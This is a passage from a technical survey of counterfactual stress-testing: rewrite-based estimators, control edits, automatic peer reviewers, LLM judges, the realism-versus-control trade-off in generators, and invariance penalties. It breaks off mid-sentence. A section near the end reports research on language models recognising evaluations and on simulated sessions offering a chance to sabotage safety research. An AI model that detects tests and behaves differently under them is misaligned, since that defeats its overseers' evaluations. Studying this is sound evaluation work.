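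| What the rewrites do to spelling | Original | Made negative | Made positive again | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite fixes typos | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only rewrites towards positive fix typos | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rewrites towards positive fix typos, and rewrites towards negative add them | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the single rewrite gives only 0.5 because the negative version gains half a point from its cleaner spelling, while the double rewrite gives the correct answer. In the second row, the single rewrite is correct because the negative version keeps the original's typos, but the second rewrite fixes them and inflates the double-rewrite estimate to 1.5. In the third row, both estimates are wrong.

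### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the double rewrite gives the right answer on average. They divide a text's features into the target W, the features Z that rewriting never alters, and the features ξ that it might alter, such as spelling.

1. **The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Each rewrite draws a new value of ξ from the same distribution, whether it makes the text positive or negative.
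2. **Their effect on the score adds to that of the target.** The score has the form R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ).

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

R₁(positive, Z) + E[R₂(ξ)] − R₁(negative, Z) − E[R₂(ξ)].

The two expectations are equal because both values of ξ come from the same distribution. They cancel, which leaves only the effect of sentiment.

The second and third rows of the table violate the first assumption, as does a language model that polishes a text a little more with each rewrite. If each rewrite fixed half of the remaining typos, and the score rose in proportion, the double rewrite in the first row would give 1.125 instead of 1. That is still closer to 1 than the 0.75 the single rewrite would give.

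The second assumption fails if good spelling matters more in some texts than in others. Suppose good spelling raises the model's output by 0.5 for a positive text and has no effect for a negative one. If every rewrite fixes typos, the double rewrite gives 1.5, which is the correct effect of sentiment for cleanly spelled texts. The effect for the original text, with its typos, is 1.

Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient for imperfect rewrites to give a correct estimate. Whether a particular language model meets them is an empirical question.

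### Rewriting back as a diagnostic

The second rewrite also checks the first. If a rewrite changed only the sentiment, reversing it should restore the original distribution of scores. Reber and colleagues tried this on chatbot conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset, using GPT-4o to rewrite them and the reward model ArmoRM to score them. The scores after two rewrites had a visibly different distribution from the original scores, which they interpret as evidence of off-target changes.

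In the first two rows of the table, the text returns with a score of 1.5 instead of 1, so the tester knows that something went wrong but can't tell from the scores alone whether to trust the single or the double rewrite. In the third row, the text returns with its original score, so the diagnostic detects no problem, although both estimates are 50% too high. Rewriting back can expose changes that accumulate, but not those that the second rewrite undoes.

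Scores can also shift because the target attribute itself has changed. One HH-RLHF text asks whether someone wants to fold clothes so that they are always the same size. The dataset labels this neutral question as negative. After a round trip through positive, the text asks about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". This is more negative than the original, so a lower score wouldn't necessarily indicate an off-target change. Reading a sample of the returned texts helps to tell these cases apart.

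### Experiments with RATE

To test the three estimators, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on a reward model. They then added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel. In one review, 30% of the words had typos:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
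| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, and the double rewrite gives 0. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The test favours the method because GPT-4o corrected nearly all typos whichever way it was rewriting.

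The second experiment measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier's output. This effect should also be close to zero. Reber and colleagues resampled roughly 9,000 film reviews so that length became increasingly correlated with sentiment. At first, half of the reviews in each class were long. By the end, all of the positive reviews were long and all of the negative ones were short. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation grew, while both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards. A single rewrite can therefore be good enough when the model under test doesn't respond much to the off-target changes.

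In a third experiment, they varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 chatbot answers. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but it shouldn't depend on this correlation. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while the two rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied least. This shows that the method is stable but doesn't establish that it is correct.

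The choice of estimator also mattered for leading reward models on ordinary data. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known bias toward long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. The developers of one of the models had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. By the double-rewrite estimate, they achieved less than by the naive one, and they may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

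The paper's examples show how this happens. One answer about video-game controls has no capital letters at the start of its sentences. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, then fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain probably came from tidier prose rather than the added length. Averaged over the eight randomly chosen examples for length, the effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite, but eight examples are far too few for a reliable estimate. A small double-rewrite effect could also mean that the second rewrite changed the length less than the first, since the instructions asked only for a "longer" or "shorter" text.

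Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with this method cost only about $60. But the method estimates an average effect, so it can't establish counterfactual invariance. The proof wouldn't apply to a flip rate computed from the two rewritten versions, because off-target changes that cancel on average can still change individual predictions.

### Control edits

Another approach is to measure how much the model reacts to edits that leave the target alone. Yang and colleagues did this with paraphrases matched to each edit's length. They also tried a simpler control, running the same prompt repeatedly to measure how much the answers varied by chance. This control is too weak on its own. Of 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model, 14 showed a larger effect than chance variation, but 12 of those 14 didn't differ significantly from a paraphrase.

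Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether peer reviews written by programs change when a paper's results no longer support its claims. They edited 133 accepted AI papers to make 391 versions with damaged reasoning and 540 control versions.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Damaged finding | A system that beat certain earlier methods now beats "all existing models" |
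| Damaged conclusion | A reported gain of 5% acquires an "even greater improvement of 7%" that no experiment supports |
| Damaged result | A consistency score changes from 0.907 to 0.807, which weakens the conclusion |
| Control | Active sentences become passive, American spelling becomes British, small language errors appear, or the layout changes |

The damaged versions differed from the originals by 579 characters on average and the controls by 771, so edit size would not explain a stronger reaction to the damaged versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared each new review with the review of the original paper on the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A good reviewer should react more strongly to the damaged papers than to the controls on all three measures.

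None of the twelve automatic reviewers did so to a statistically significant degree on any measure. Most of them used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. Their reviews changed a lot, but they also changed after the control edits. Depending on the reviewer, only 27% to 57% of the statements matched between the reviews from before and after a control edit. Someone who had tested only the damaged papers could easily have mistaken this instability for a reaction to the bad reasoning.

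To confirm that the measures work, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer that always mentions the flaw and lowers the score. The difference was significant on all three measures. However, the rest of each simulated review only paraphrases the review of the original, so these reviews probably vary less than real ones, making the reaction to the flaw easier to detect. If a real reviewer caught only an occasional flaw, the variation in its reviews could still hide its reaction.

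Newer models can find many inserted errors when researchers check the reviews for each one. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers and checked whether each review mentioned them. The errors included wrong numbers, faulty equations, misquoted citations and internal contradictions. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. With a one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% and 11%, respectively. These results are compatible with the earlier study, which used older models, tested a narrower skill and measured average changes in the reviews.

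Zubeldia and colleagues used unedited copies of the papers as their control. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in these copies were clearly false, although mathematical objections were much less reliable. Unedited copies measure false alarms, but they can't show whether a reviewer noticed the inserted error or an awkward passage left by the editing model. Copies with harmless edits by the same model would test this. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a similar benchmark with 713 inserted errors, and list avoiding such giveaways among the main challenges.

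### Can people check the edits?

Dycke and Gurevych asked three postgraduate researchers to examine 92 of the damaged papers, and the researchers judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 79.4% were minimal. Neither problem explains why the automatic reviewers failed to react. If a tenth of the edits did no damage, the average reaction would shrink by only about a tenth, and edits that changed more than necessary should have made a reaction more likely.

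The researchers often disagreed about whether an edit had damaged the paper. Their agreement on this was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 on whether the edit was minimal. It is easy to see whether an edit changed sentiment or gender, but much harder to see whether it changed an abstract feature such as soundness.

People also disagree about whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers judged 282 rewritten scientific claims and accepted 81.8%. Their agreement was only 0.25 on a similar scale, so the true share of good rewrites could be noticeably higher or lower.

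People can check an edit more easily when the text is short and the edit is small. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published papers and had a language model insert one methodological flaw into each. The descriptions were about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. One automatic filter rejected a pair if the same experiment could satisfy both descriptions, because then the target hadn't changed. Another looked for unnatural prose and other clues to which version had been altered. In a human audit of a sample, an estimated 86% of the pairs were valid.

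The remaining 14% matter when interpreting the scores. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound version in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing, but some of its failures may be due to faulty pairs. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for certain models, which probably increased the share of faulty ones, since a model can't find a flaw in a pair that has no real flaw.

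### Can language models check them?

Human checks are slow, so researchers often use a language model to judge the edits. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such judges with 90 people on whether an edit had changed the correct label, which is only the first of the two checks. Even the best judge's estimate of the success rate differed from the people's by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

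The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the writer and had no extra training on the dataset. They came closest to the human result about twice as often as they came furthest from it. Judges trained on the dataset came closest only about half as often as they came furthest, even though they were generally the most accurate on its ordinary examples. They may have learned patterns in the original texts that don't hold in the edited ones.

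Even an independent judge may overestimate how many edits changed the label. Qwen2.5-7B edited film-review sentences and classified 86% of its edits as having changed the label. Six other models, including several from other families, put the figure between 84% and 88%, but people put it at 62%. Although the human figure comes from only 45 edits, sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so all seven models probably overestimated.

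*VoirDire* explains mathematically why agreement among judges isn't enough. Suppose a panel's scores depend on two independent factors, the text's quality and its formatting, and both vary equally. Even with unlimited data, we can't tell from the scores alone which pattern of agreement reflects quality. The paper proposes giving the judges texts that differ only in formatting and measuring how their scores change. This raises the original problem again, because the edits must change nothing but the formatting, although programmed checks remove some of the bad rewrites.

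This limits the value of panels such as the one Zubeldia and colleagues assembled from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. All three judges agreed in 93.5% of cases, but a person checked the verdicts for only one paper. A mixed panel protects against the preferences of a single model family but not against preferences that all the families share, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested were strongly influenced by superficial features.

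The risk is greatest when the same model writes and grades the edits. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, had Llama 3 70B rewrite executives' presentations in one of six ways, such as making them sound more optimistic or more uncertain. A second copy of the model then graded the rewrites, and Matera kept only those with the top grade. The paper presents the shared model as an advantage because it interprets the text consistently in both roles. But if Llama associates optimism with smoother prose, it may make the prose smoother and still give the rewrite the top grade.

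Matera estimates each effect by subtracting the forecast predicted for the original presentation from the forecast predicted for the rewrite. Any polish that Llama adds to every presentation it rewrites therefore counts towards all six effects. Comparing the rewrite with a version rewritten back towards the original, or a more optimistic rewrite with a less optimistic one, would remove the polish that both versions share.

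A program can catch some off-target changes without a judge by comparing word counts, spelling mistakes and numbers before and after an edit. This check would have shown that typos disappeared from Reber and colleagues' film reviews. Changes in tone and emphasis are harder to count, so checking for them still requires human readers or control edits.

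## How much realism does control cost?

Some off-target changes, such as corrected typos, come from a generator's tendencies. Others may be harder to avoid, because a generator that produces realistic inputs has learned which features go together. Suppose a tester wants to replace the beach with snow in a photograph of a man in swimming trunks. Control means changing only the background, so the man keeps his trunks. But realism means producing a picture that could plausibly have come from the same source as the real photographs, which suggests giving him a coat.

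The argument that realism and control conflict has three premises:

1. In real data, features occur together.
2. Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed therefore produces combinations that the generator has rarely seen.
3. A generator trained on real data then either fails to make the change or alters the companion features too.

The size of the conflict depends on the features. Let z be the original setting, z′ the new one, and r everything else in the picture. The cost in realism of keeping r is roughly

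log P(r | z) − log P(r | z′).

In a made-up example, 30% of people photographed on beaches wear swimming trunks, compared with 0.1% of people photographed in snow. Changing the background from beach to snow while keeping the trunks makes the picture 300 times less typical. If 20% of people wear sunglasses in both settings, keeping the sunglasses does not make the picture less typical.

### When the conflict disappears

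The first premise fails when the chosen feature is independent of the rest. For example, Veitch and colleagues added a random bit to Amazon reviews, and either value fits any review equally well.

The second premise depends on the generator's training data, which may differ from the tester's dataset. Stable Diffusion, for example, drew mostly empty plates, so plates with food were harder to get, even though ImageNet has plenty of them.

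The third premise applies only to generators that learn from co-occurrence. A template can combine any name with any sentence, and a 3D renderer can put any object in any scene. The result may look odd, but the tool won't add a coat that nobody asked for.

The conflict also shrinks if the tester wants a causal counterfactual instead of a minimal edit, because the coat is then an effect of the snow and should change with it.

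### Closeness and diversity in text

Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with three models that had no extra training, using 300 sentences. RoBERTa replaced single words, T5 filled blanks with phrases, and GPT-2 continued each sentence from only its first two words. The table shows how much the outputs differed from the originals in their words and grammatical trees. Self-BLEU measures how similar the outputs for one sentence are to each other, so a lower score means more diversity.

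| Generator | Word distance | Tree distance | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.47 |
| Polyjuice | 0.25 | 2.13 | 0.34 |
| T5 | probably 0.52 | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 0.70 | 6.35 | 0.18 |

The paper prints T5's word distance as "9,52", which can't be right for a normalised distance. It is probably a misprint for 0.52, which would also match T5's position in the tree distances.

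From RoBERTa to Polyjuice to T5, the outputs become more diverse and less close to the original text. But GPT-2's outputs were further from the original than T5's and less diverse, so greater distance doesn't guarantee diversity. These measures don't capture realism, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the conflict between control and realism.

Given "It is ___ great for kids", models without control codes filled the blank with "also" or "fun and" when the tester wanted "not". Those words fit the sentence but didn't make the intended change, as expected from the third premise. Training with control codes made negations much more common, so this failure can be at least partly fixed.

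Tailor's training suggests that such a fix may make some sentences less realistic. Unlikelihood training, which penalises text that doesn't match the codes, raised the closeness score from 58.5% to 64.3% and improved control. But Ross and colleagues suspect that it also causes the gibberish Tailor occasionally produces.

The closeness score compares the phrases that should have changed with those that did. It counts a phrase as changed if at least half of its words differ. Ross and colleagues picked one phrase to change in each of 1,000 sentences and varied how much of the sentence the model could rewrite. Closeness was highest (67.4%) when they masked only the chosen phrase. Masking two other phrases lowered it by 3%, and inserting six extra blanks lowered it by 6%.

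Extra blanks are meant to let the model put new text wherever it reads most naturally. On another 1,000 sentences, six extra blanks raised what Ross and colleagues call the likelihood ratio from 0.93 to 0.95. Despite its name, this is GPT-2's loss on the edited sentence divided by its loss on the original, so a value below 1.0 means the edited sentence is more predictable. The edited sentences were already more predictable than the originals, and the extra blanks made them slightly less so. Ross and colleagues treat this as an improvement because their target is 1.0, where both sentences are equally predictable, but even by that standard the gain in realism is small.

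### Rare combinations in images

For the ImageNet* benchmark, Vendrow and colleagues report the share of generated images that pass their CLIP filters. These are some of the results:

| Requested change | Images that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the water | 60.1% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| Orange object | 41.0% |
| Embroidery | 33.0% |
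| With a person | 29.9% |

Part of this pattern fits the argument, since bright sunlight is common in photographs and embroidered versions of most objects are rare. But the request for a person next to the object had the lowest pass rate of all 23, even though people often appear next to objects in photographs. Stable Diffusion may have trouble drawing two separate things, or the person may take up so much of the picture that it no longer matches the caption for the object.

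Changed images must pass a second filter that unchanged images skip, so the fall from 92.6% to 60.1% for water doesn't measure the effect of rarity alone.

Vendrow and colleagues set the object threshold so that 80% of real ImageNet photographs would pass, but 92.6% of the unchanged generated images passed. By CLIP's measure, the generated images match their class names better than real photographs do. This suggests that the generator tends to produce typical examples even when no change is requested.

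In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer generators on scenes that break the laws of nature. Each of their 1,092 scenarios has three prompts. The first describes an ordinary scene, the second changes a law and states the visible result, and the third changes the law but the generator must work out the result. Vision-language models scored the images from 0 to 1. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's scores for four of the generators.

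| Generator | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Every generator did worse when the law changed, even when the prompt described what to draw. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a generator that scored below 0.5 on the ordinary scene automatically received 0 for both altered versions.

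Few stress tests need a new law of nature, and another of Lei and colleagues' experiments is closer to ordinary testing. They matched each of 113 pairs of concepts that rarely appear together with a common pair. Ten open models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones, and each model's score fell by 0.07 to 0.15. The third premise therefore describes a real tendency, but the generators produced most of the rare combinations.

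Names seem to contribute to the problem. In the prompts that changed a law and stated the result, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of objects or attributes with descriptions. Scores rose for all ten open models, by 0.01 to 0.09. This fits the idea that a familiar name leads a model to include what usually goes with it, though the gains are too small for this to be the main cause.

Lei and colleagues also suspect that stronger knowledge of the real world can make altered scenes harder to draw. Open models that scored higher on ordinary scenes didn't always score higher on altered ones. But the four closed models beat all ten open ones on both kinds of scene. A generator may have to give up some realism for control on a particular request, but a better generator can offer more of both.

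### Asking for the smallest change

Keeping an edit small can also conflict with making the requested change at all. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studied self-generated counterfactuals, where a language model edits an input to change its own prediction. In one task, seven models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest edit that would change each answer.

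On average, 97.14% of edits succeeded when the request was only for an edit that would change the prediction, compared with 36.30% when the request was for the smallest such edit.

OpenAI's o3 made both kinds of error on a similar task about house prices. When it wasn't asked for a small edit, its edits always changed its prediction but were often far larger than necessary. When it had to make a house worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When it was asked for a small edit, only about 40% of its edits changed the prediction, though those that did were very close to the smallest possible.

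Realism can't explain this trade-off. The house data include every combination of features, even a 500-square-foot home with five bedrooms and four floors, and the models were free to use any of them. Every input also had a smallest successful edit, so the two goals were compatible. Mayne and colleagues think the models failed because they didn't predict their own answers. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B. Telling the model to try raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

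These success rates don't apply directly to ordinary stress tests, but an instruction to "change as little as possible" might have a similar effect on other edits. For example, a model asked to make a review negative could make it only lukewarm.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models to edit inputs to reach a specific target answer. Llama 3.3 70B reached the target for 94% of film-review sentences but only 13% of maths problems. In one maths problem, a Llama model had to change the answer from 16 to 25. It increased the first amount of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. A nearly identical edit, to 3.5 pounds, would have given 25.

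They also asked the models to first identify the reasons for their prediction and then change only those parts. For Llama 3.3's edits to decision-making scenarios, the average edit distance fell from 30% to 11% of the text's length, but the success rate fell from 90% to 47%. On NLI, the same instruction increased the edit distance from 38% to 77% and the success rate from 87% to 91%.

The success rate can also depend on what the model sees when it answers the edited question. On the maths problems, Mistral Small gave the target answer to none of its edited questions in a new conversation, but to 86% of them when it could still see the request for the edit. Testers should therefore present the edited input in a new conversation, because otherwise the model may repeat the answer it was told to aim for.

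Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and NLI. Each doubling in model size came with a 12-point increase in the share of edits that changed the model's prediction, and the edits generally stayed close to the originals. Again, asking for the reasons first produced edits that were closer to the originals but changed fewer predictions.

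Mayne and colleagues saw no clear advantage for more capable models, perhaps because their tasks were different. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will change almost any sentiment model's answer, but whether a particular model predicts that a 38-year-old graduate earns over $50,000 depends on that model's decision boundary. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might predict their own answers better.

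### What a realism filter removes

Testers often discard edits that look unrealistic. This removes gibberish and images without the right object, but it can also remove the rare cases the test was meant to cover.

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 images of animals in odd places, and every image shows the right animal. In 600 images the combination of animal and place is slightly unusual, and a classifier gets 90% of these right. In the other 400 it is very unusual, and the classifier gets 50% right. Its overall accuracy is 74%. A realism filter then keeps 540 of the slightly unusual images and 120 of the very unusual ones. If the classifier's accuracy within each group stays the same, its overall accuracy rises to about 83%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

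The CLIP filter that Dünkel and colleagues examined tended to remove the harder valid images. In ImageNet*, a whole class can drop out of the results for a given change if too few of its images survive filtering, so the results cover only the combinations that the generator can draw convincingly.

For text, Wu and colleagues warn that a strict fluency filter may reject edits that are fluent but surprising. For example, a language model may give "It is great for no one" a low probability because the sentence is unexpected, which is also why human writers miss it.

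A better filter would check only whether the edit is valid, meaning that the image still shows the object or the sentence still makes sense. Automatic filters can't fully separate validity from typicality, so it helps to have a person check a sample of the rejected edits. Reporting the model's accuracy with and without the filter would also show how much the filter matters.

### Can models tell that an input is artificial?

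Low realism also causes a problem if the model under test detects artificial inputs and treats them differently. The LANCE experiment suggests this matters little for image classifiers, since regenerating photographs from their original captions barely changed accuracy. Language models may be more sensitive because they can detect that they are being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looks for signs of this inside six open models. It uses 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to compute a direction in each model's internal activations, then uses that direction to separate real chatbot requests from questions in an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the separation scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

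The benchmark questions also differ from ordinary requests in topic and style, which may account for some of the separation. Even if the models do recognise tests, at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions gave no sign of it.

More realistic tests are harder to recognise. In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated sessions with the coding assistant Claude Code by copying its tools and the way it manages a conversation. They then showed Claude models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be a test. When the simulated sessions involved ordinary tasks, the best model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

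The researchers had designed the simulation for a rarer situation, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. All the models they compared judged these sessions more test-like than real sessions. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable, even with realistic tools and messages, because companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks such tests involve.

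Neither study measured whether recognising a test changed a model's answers, but evaluators take the possibility seriously. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

Having the same model rewrite both members of a counterfactual pair makes them equally artificial. This doesn't help if the edit itself reveals the test, for example when an unusual detail about a patient's background makes a medical question look like a check for bias.

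### Which to favour

To find out whether a model relies on a particular feature, a tester should favour control over realism. For example, the tester could change the background of a photograph of a man in swimming trunks to snow and leave his clothes as they are. If a classifier stops recognising him, a change of clothes can't be the reason, but the oddness of the picture could be. The tester should therefore also try an equally odd picture without snow, such as the same man in his trunks in an office.

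Realism matters more for estimating how often a model will fail in use. Few people wear swimming trunks in the snow, so a failure on that picture reveals little about how the model handles ordinary winter photographs. For this estimate, the man should be wearing a coat, and the mix of test images should match what the model will encounter. Real photographs from the new setting are better still, if they exist.

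Testers searching for unknown weaknesses can accept less realism and less control in exchange for diversity, because they can confirm each suspected failure later with a more controlled edit. When they test rare but serious situations, such as an opportunity for sabotage, they have to keep the unusual event and make everything around it as realistic as possible.

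## Can invariance be checked without counterfactual examples?

Edits can change more than they should, so it would be useful to check invariance on real data alone. Real data never contains both members of a counterfactual pair, since nobody reviews the same film in two genres. But if a dataset records Z, in this case genre, a tester can compare a model's predictions for comedies with its predictions for romances. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model's predictions must show a particular statistical pattern, which depends on how the data arose.

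### Three patterns

An invariant model can use only X₀, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. If X₀ is independent of Z, the model's predictions must be independent of Z too. The rest of the proof is to find when X₀ is independent of Z, which follows from standard rules for reading causal graphs.

In anti-causal data, such as film reviews written to explain a rating, genre may be correlated with the rating. Complaints about the sound quality depend on the rating, so they are correlated with genre too. But among reviews with the same rating, they reveal nothing about genre. The predictions of an invariant model therefore satisfy

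f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

which means that they are independent of Z among examples with the same label Y.

Suppose viewers like 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films, and an invariant model correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative reviews in both genres.

| Share predicted positive | Comedy | Horror |
|---|---|---|
| Among positive reviews | 90% | 90% |
| Among negative reviews | 10% | 10% |
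| Among all reviews | 74% | 42% |

A tester who looked only at the last row would wrongly conclude that the model uses genre.

The pattern is different for causal data with confounding but no selection. In the earlier example, where book buyers are more generous than clothes buyers with both praise and helpful votes, sentiment is correlated with votes but not with the useful facts in a review, which make up X₀. The predictions must therefore be independent of Z outright:

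f(X) ⊥ Z.

Comparing reviews with the same number of votes would create a correlation between sentiment and useful facts here. Negative reviews are more likely to come from clothes buyers, and readers of clothes reviews vote less. A negative review that still has many votes therefore probably contains more useful facts than a positive review with the same number.

The third case is causal data with selection but no confounding. Suppose a shop keeps every positive review but only the negative reviews that received many votes. The negative reviews it keeps will then contain more useful facts on average. This correlation disappears among reviews with the same number of votes, so the pattern is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This also requires the association between Y and Z to be purely spurious. Otherwise, sentiment could affect votes through the text, and comparing reviews with equal votes would create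 a new correlation.

### The link to group fairness

When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, these patterns match two standard definitions of group fairness. Demographic parity requires each prediction to be equally common in every group. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true label.

| Data | Predictions of an invariant model | Fairness definition |
|---|---|---|
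| Anti-causal | Independent of Z given Y | Equalized odds |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | Independent of Z | Demographic parity |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | Independent of Z given Y | Equalized odds |

Counterfactual fairness therefore implies one definition or the other, depending on the causal structure. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third definition, calibration, which requires people who receive the same prediction to have the same rate of true outcomes in every group. Calibration applies when selection depends on the model's inputs, as when a bank has data only on people whose finances led them to choose that bank.

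In a test on census income data with a simulated protected attribute, a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair had an equalized-odds gap of only 0.002 when selection depended on the label. Its demographic-parity gap was 0.132 and its calibration gap was 0.223, so an auditor who relied on either of those metrics would have wrongly called it unfair.

### Turning the pattern into a penalty

A developer can also train a model to show the right pattern by adding a penalty to the training loss. Veitch and colleagues base this penalty on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two distributions differ.

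Comparing average predictions isn't enough, because two groups can have the same average but different distributions. For example, if every prediction in one group is 0.5, while half in the other are 0.1 and half are 0.9, both averages are 0.5. MMD measures the largest difference between the groups' averages across many smooth functions of the predictions. Here, a function that is high near 0.5 and low elsewhere would reveal the difference. With a suitable set of functions, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

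For binary Y and Z, the marginal penalty compares all examples with Z = 0 to all examples with Z = 1:

MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)).

The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results:

MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1)).

The model then minimises

prediction loss + λ × penalty,

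where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer needs to know Z for the training examples, but the finished model doesn't take it as an input.

The two penalties generally conflict when Y and Z are correlated. In the film example, a perfect model would predict "positive" for 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films. The conditional penalty would be zero, but the marginal penalty would push the model to make mistakes.

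### Stress tests on Amazon reviews

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery to test whether the penalties also reduce sensitivity to individual edits.

The first experiment used the planted suffixes described earlier, which turn "the" into "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy" depending on a random bit. The model predicted whether a review gave at least four stars. The researchers resampled the data so that the bit matched the label in only 30% of reviews, which made the bit useful for predicting the label. They then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how many predictions changed.

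This data is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches its causal structure. It reduced the flip rate to 1.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The lowest flip rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make the model less sensitive to the suffixes, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

The second experiment used the star rating as a proxy for real sentiment. In the causal version, the model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. In the anti-causal version, it predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which boots, for example, often lack. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

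In both versions, the matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive than it would have been with no penalty.

Veitch and colleagues don't explain this result, but the correlation in the data suggests a reason. They sampled the reviews so that 70% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones were for products tagged "Clothing". The marginal penalty pushes the model to predict "Clothing" at the same rate in both groups. A model that recognises clothing well could do this by raising its prediction whenever a review contains a positive adjective, and the penalty would then reward it for using sentiment.

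### Independence without invariance

Veitch and colleagues call their condition necessary but not sufficient for invariance. It constrains only the distribution of predictions, so individual predictions can still change when Z changes. A model can also satisfy the condition without being invariant if the training data lacks some values of Z or the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the text. Veitch and colleagues still consider the condition the closest substitute for invariance that observational data can provide.

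Fawkes and Evans show how large the gap can be. If a model predicts either 0 or 1, and a feature Z is also either 0 or 1, each example must be one of four types: the prediction is always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z.

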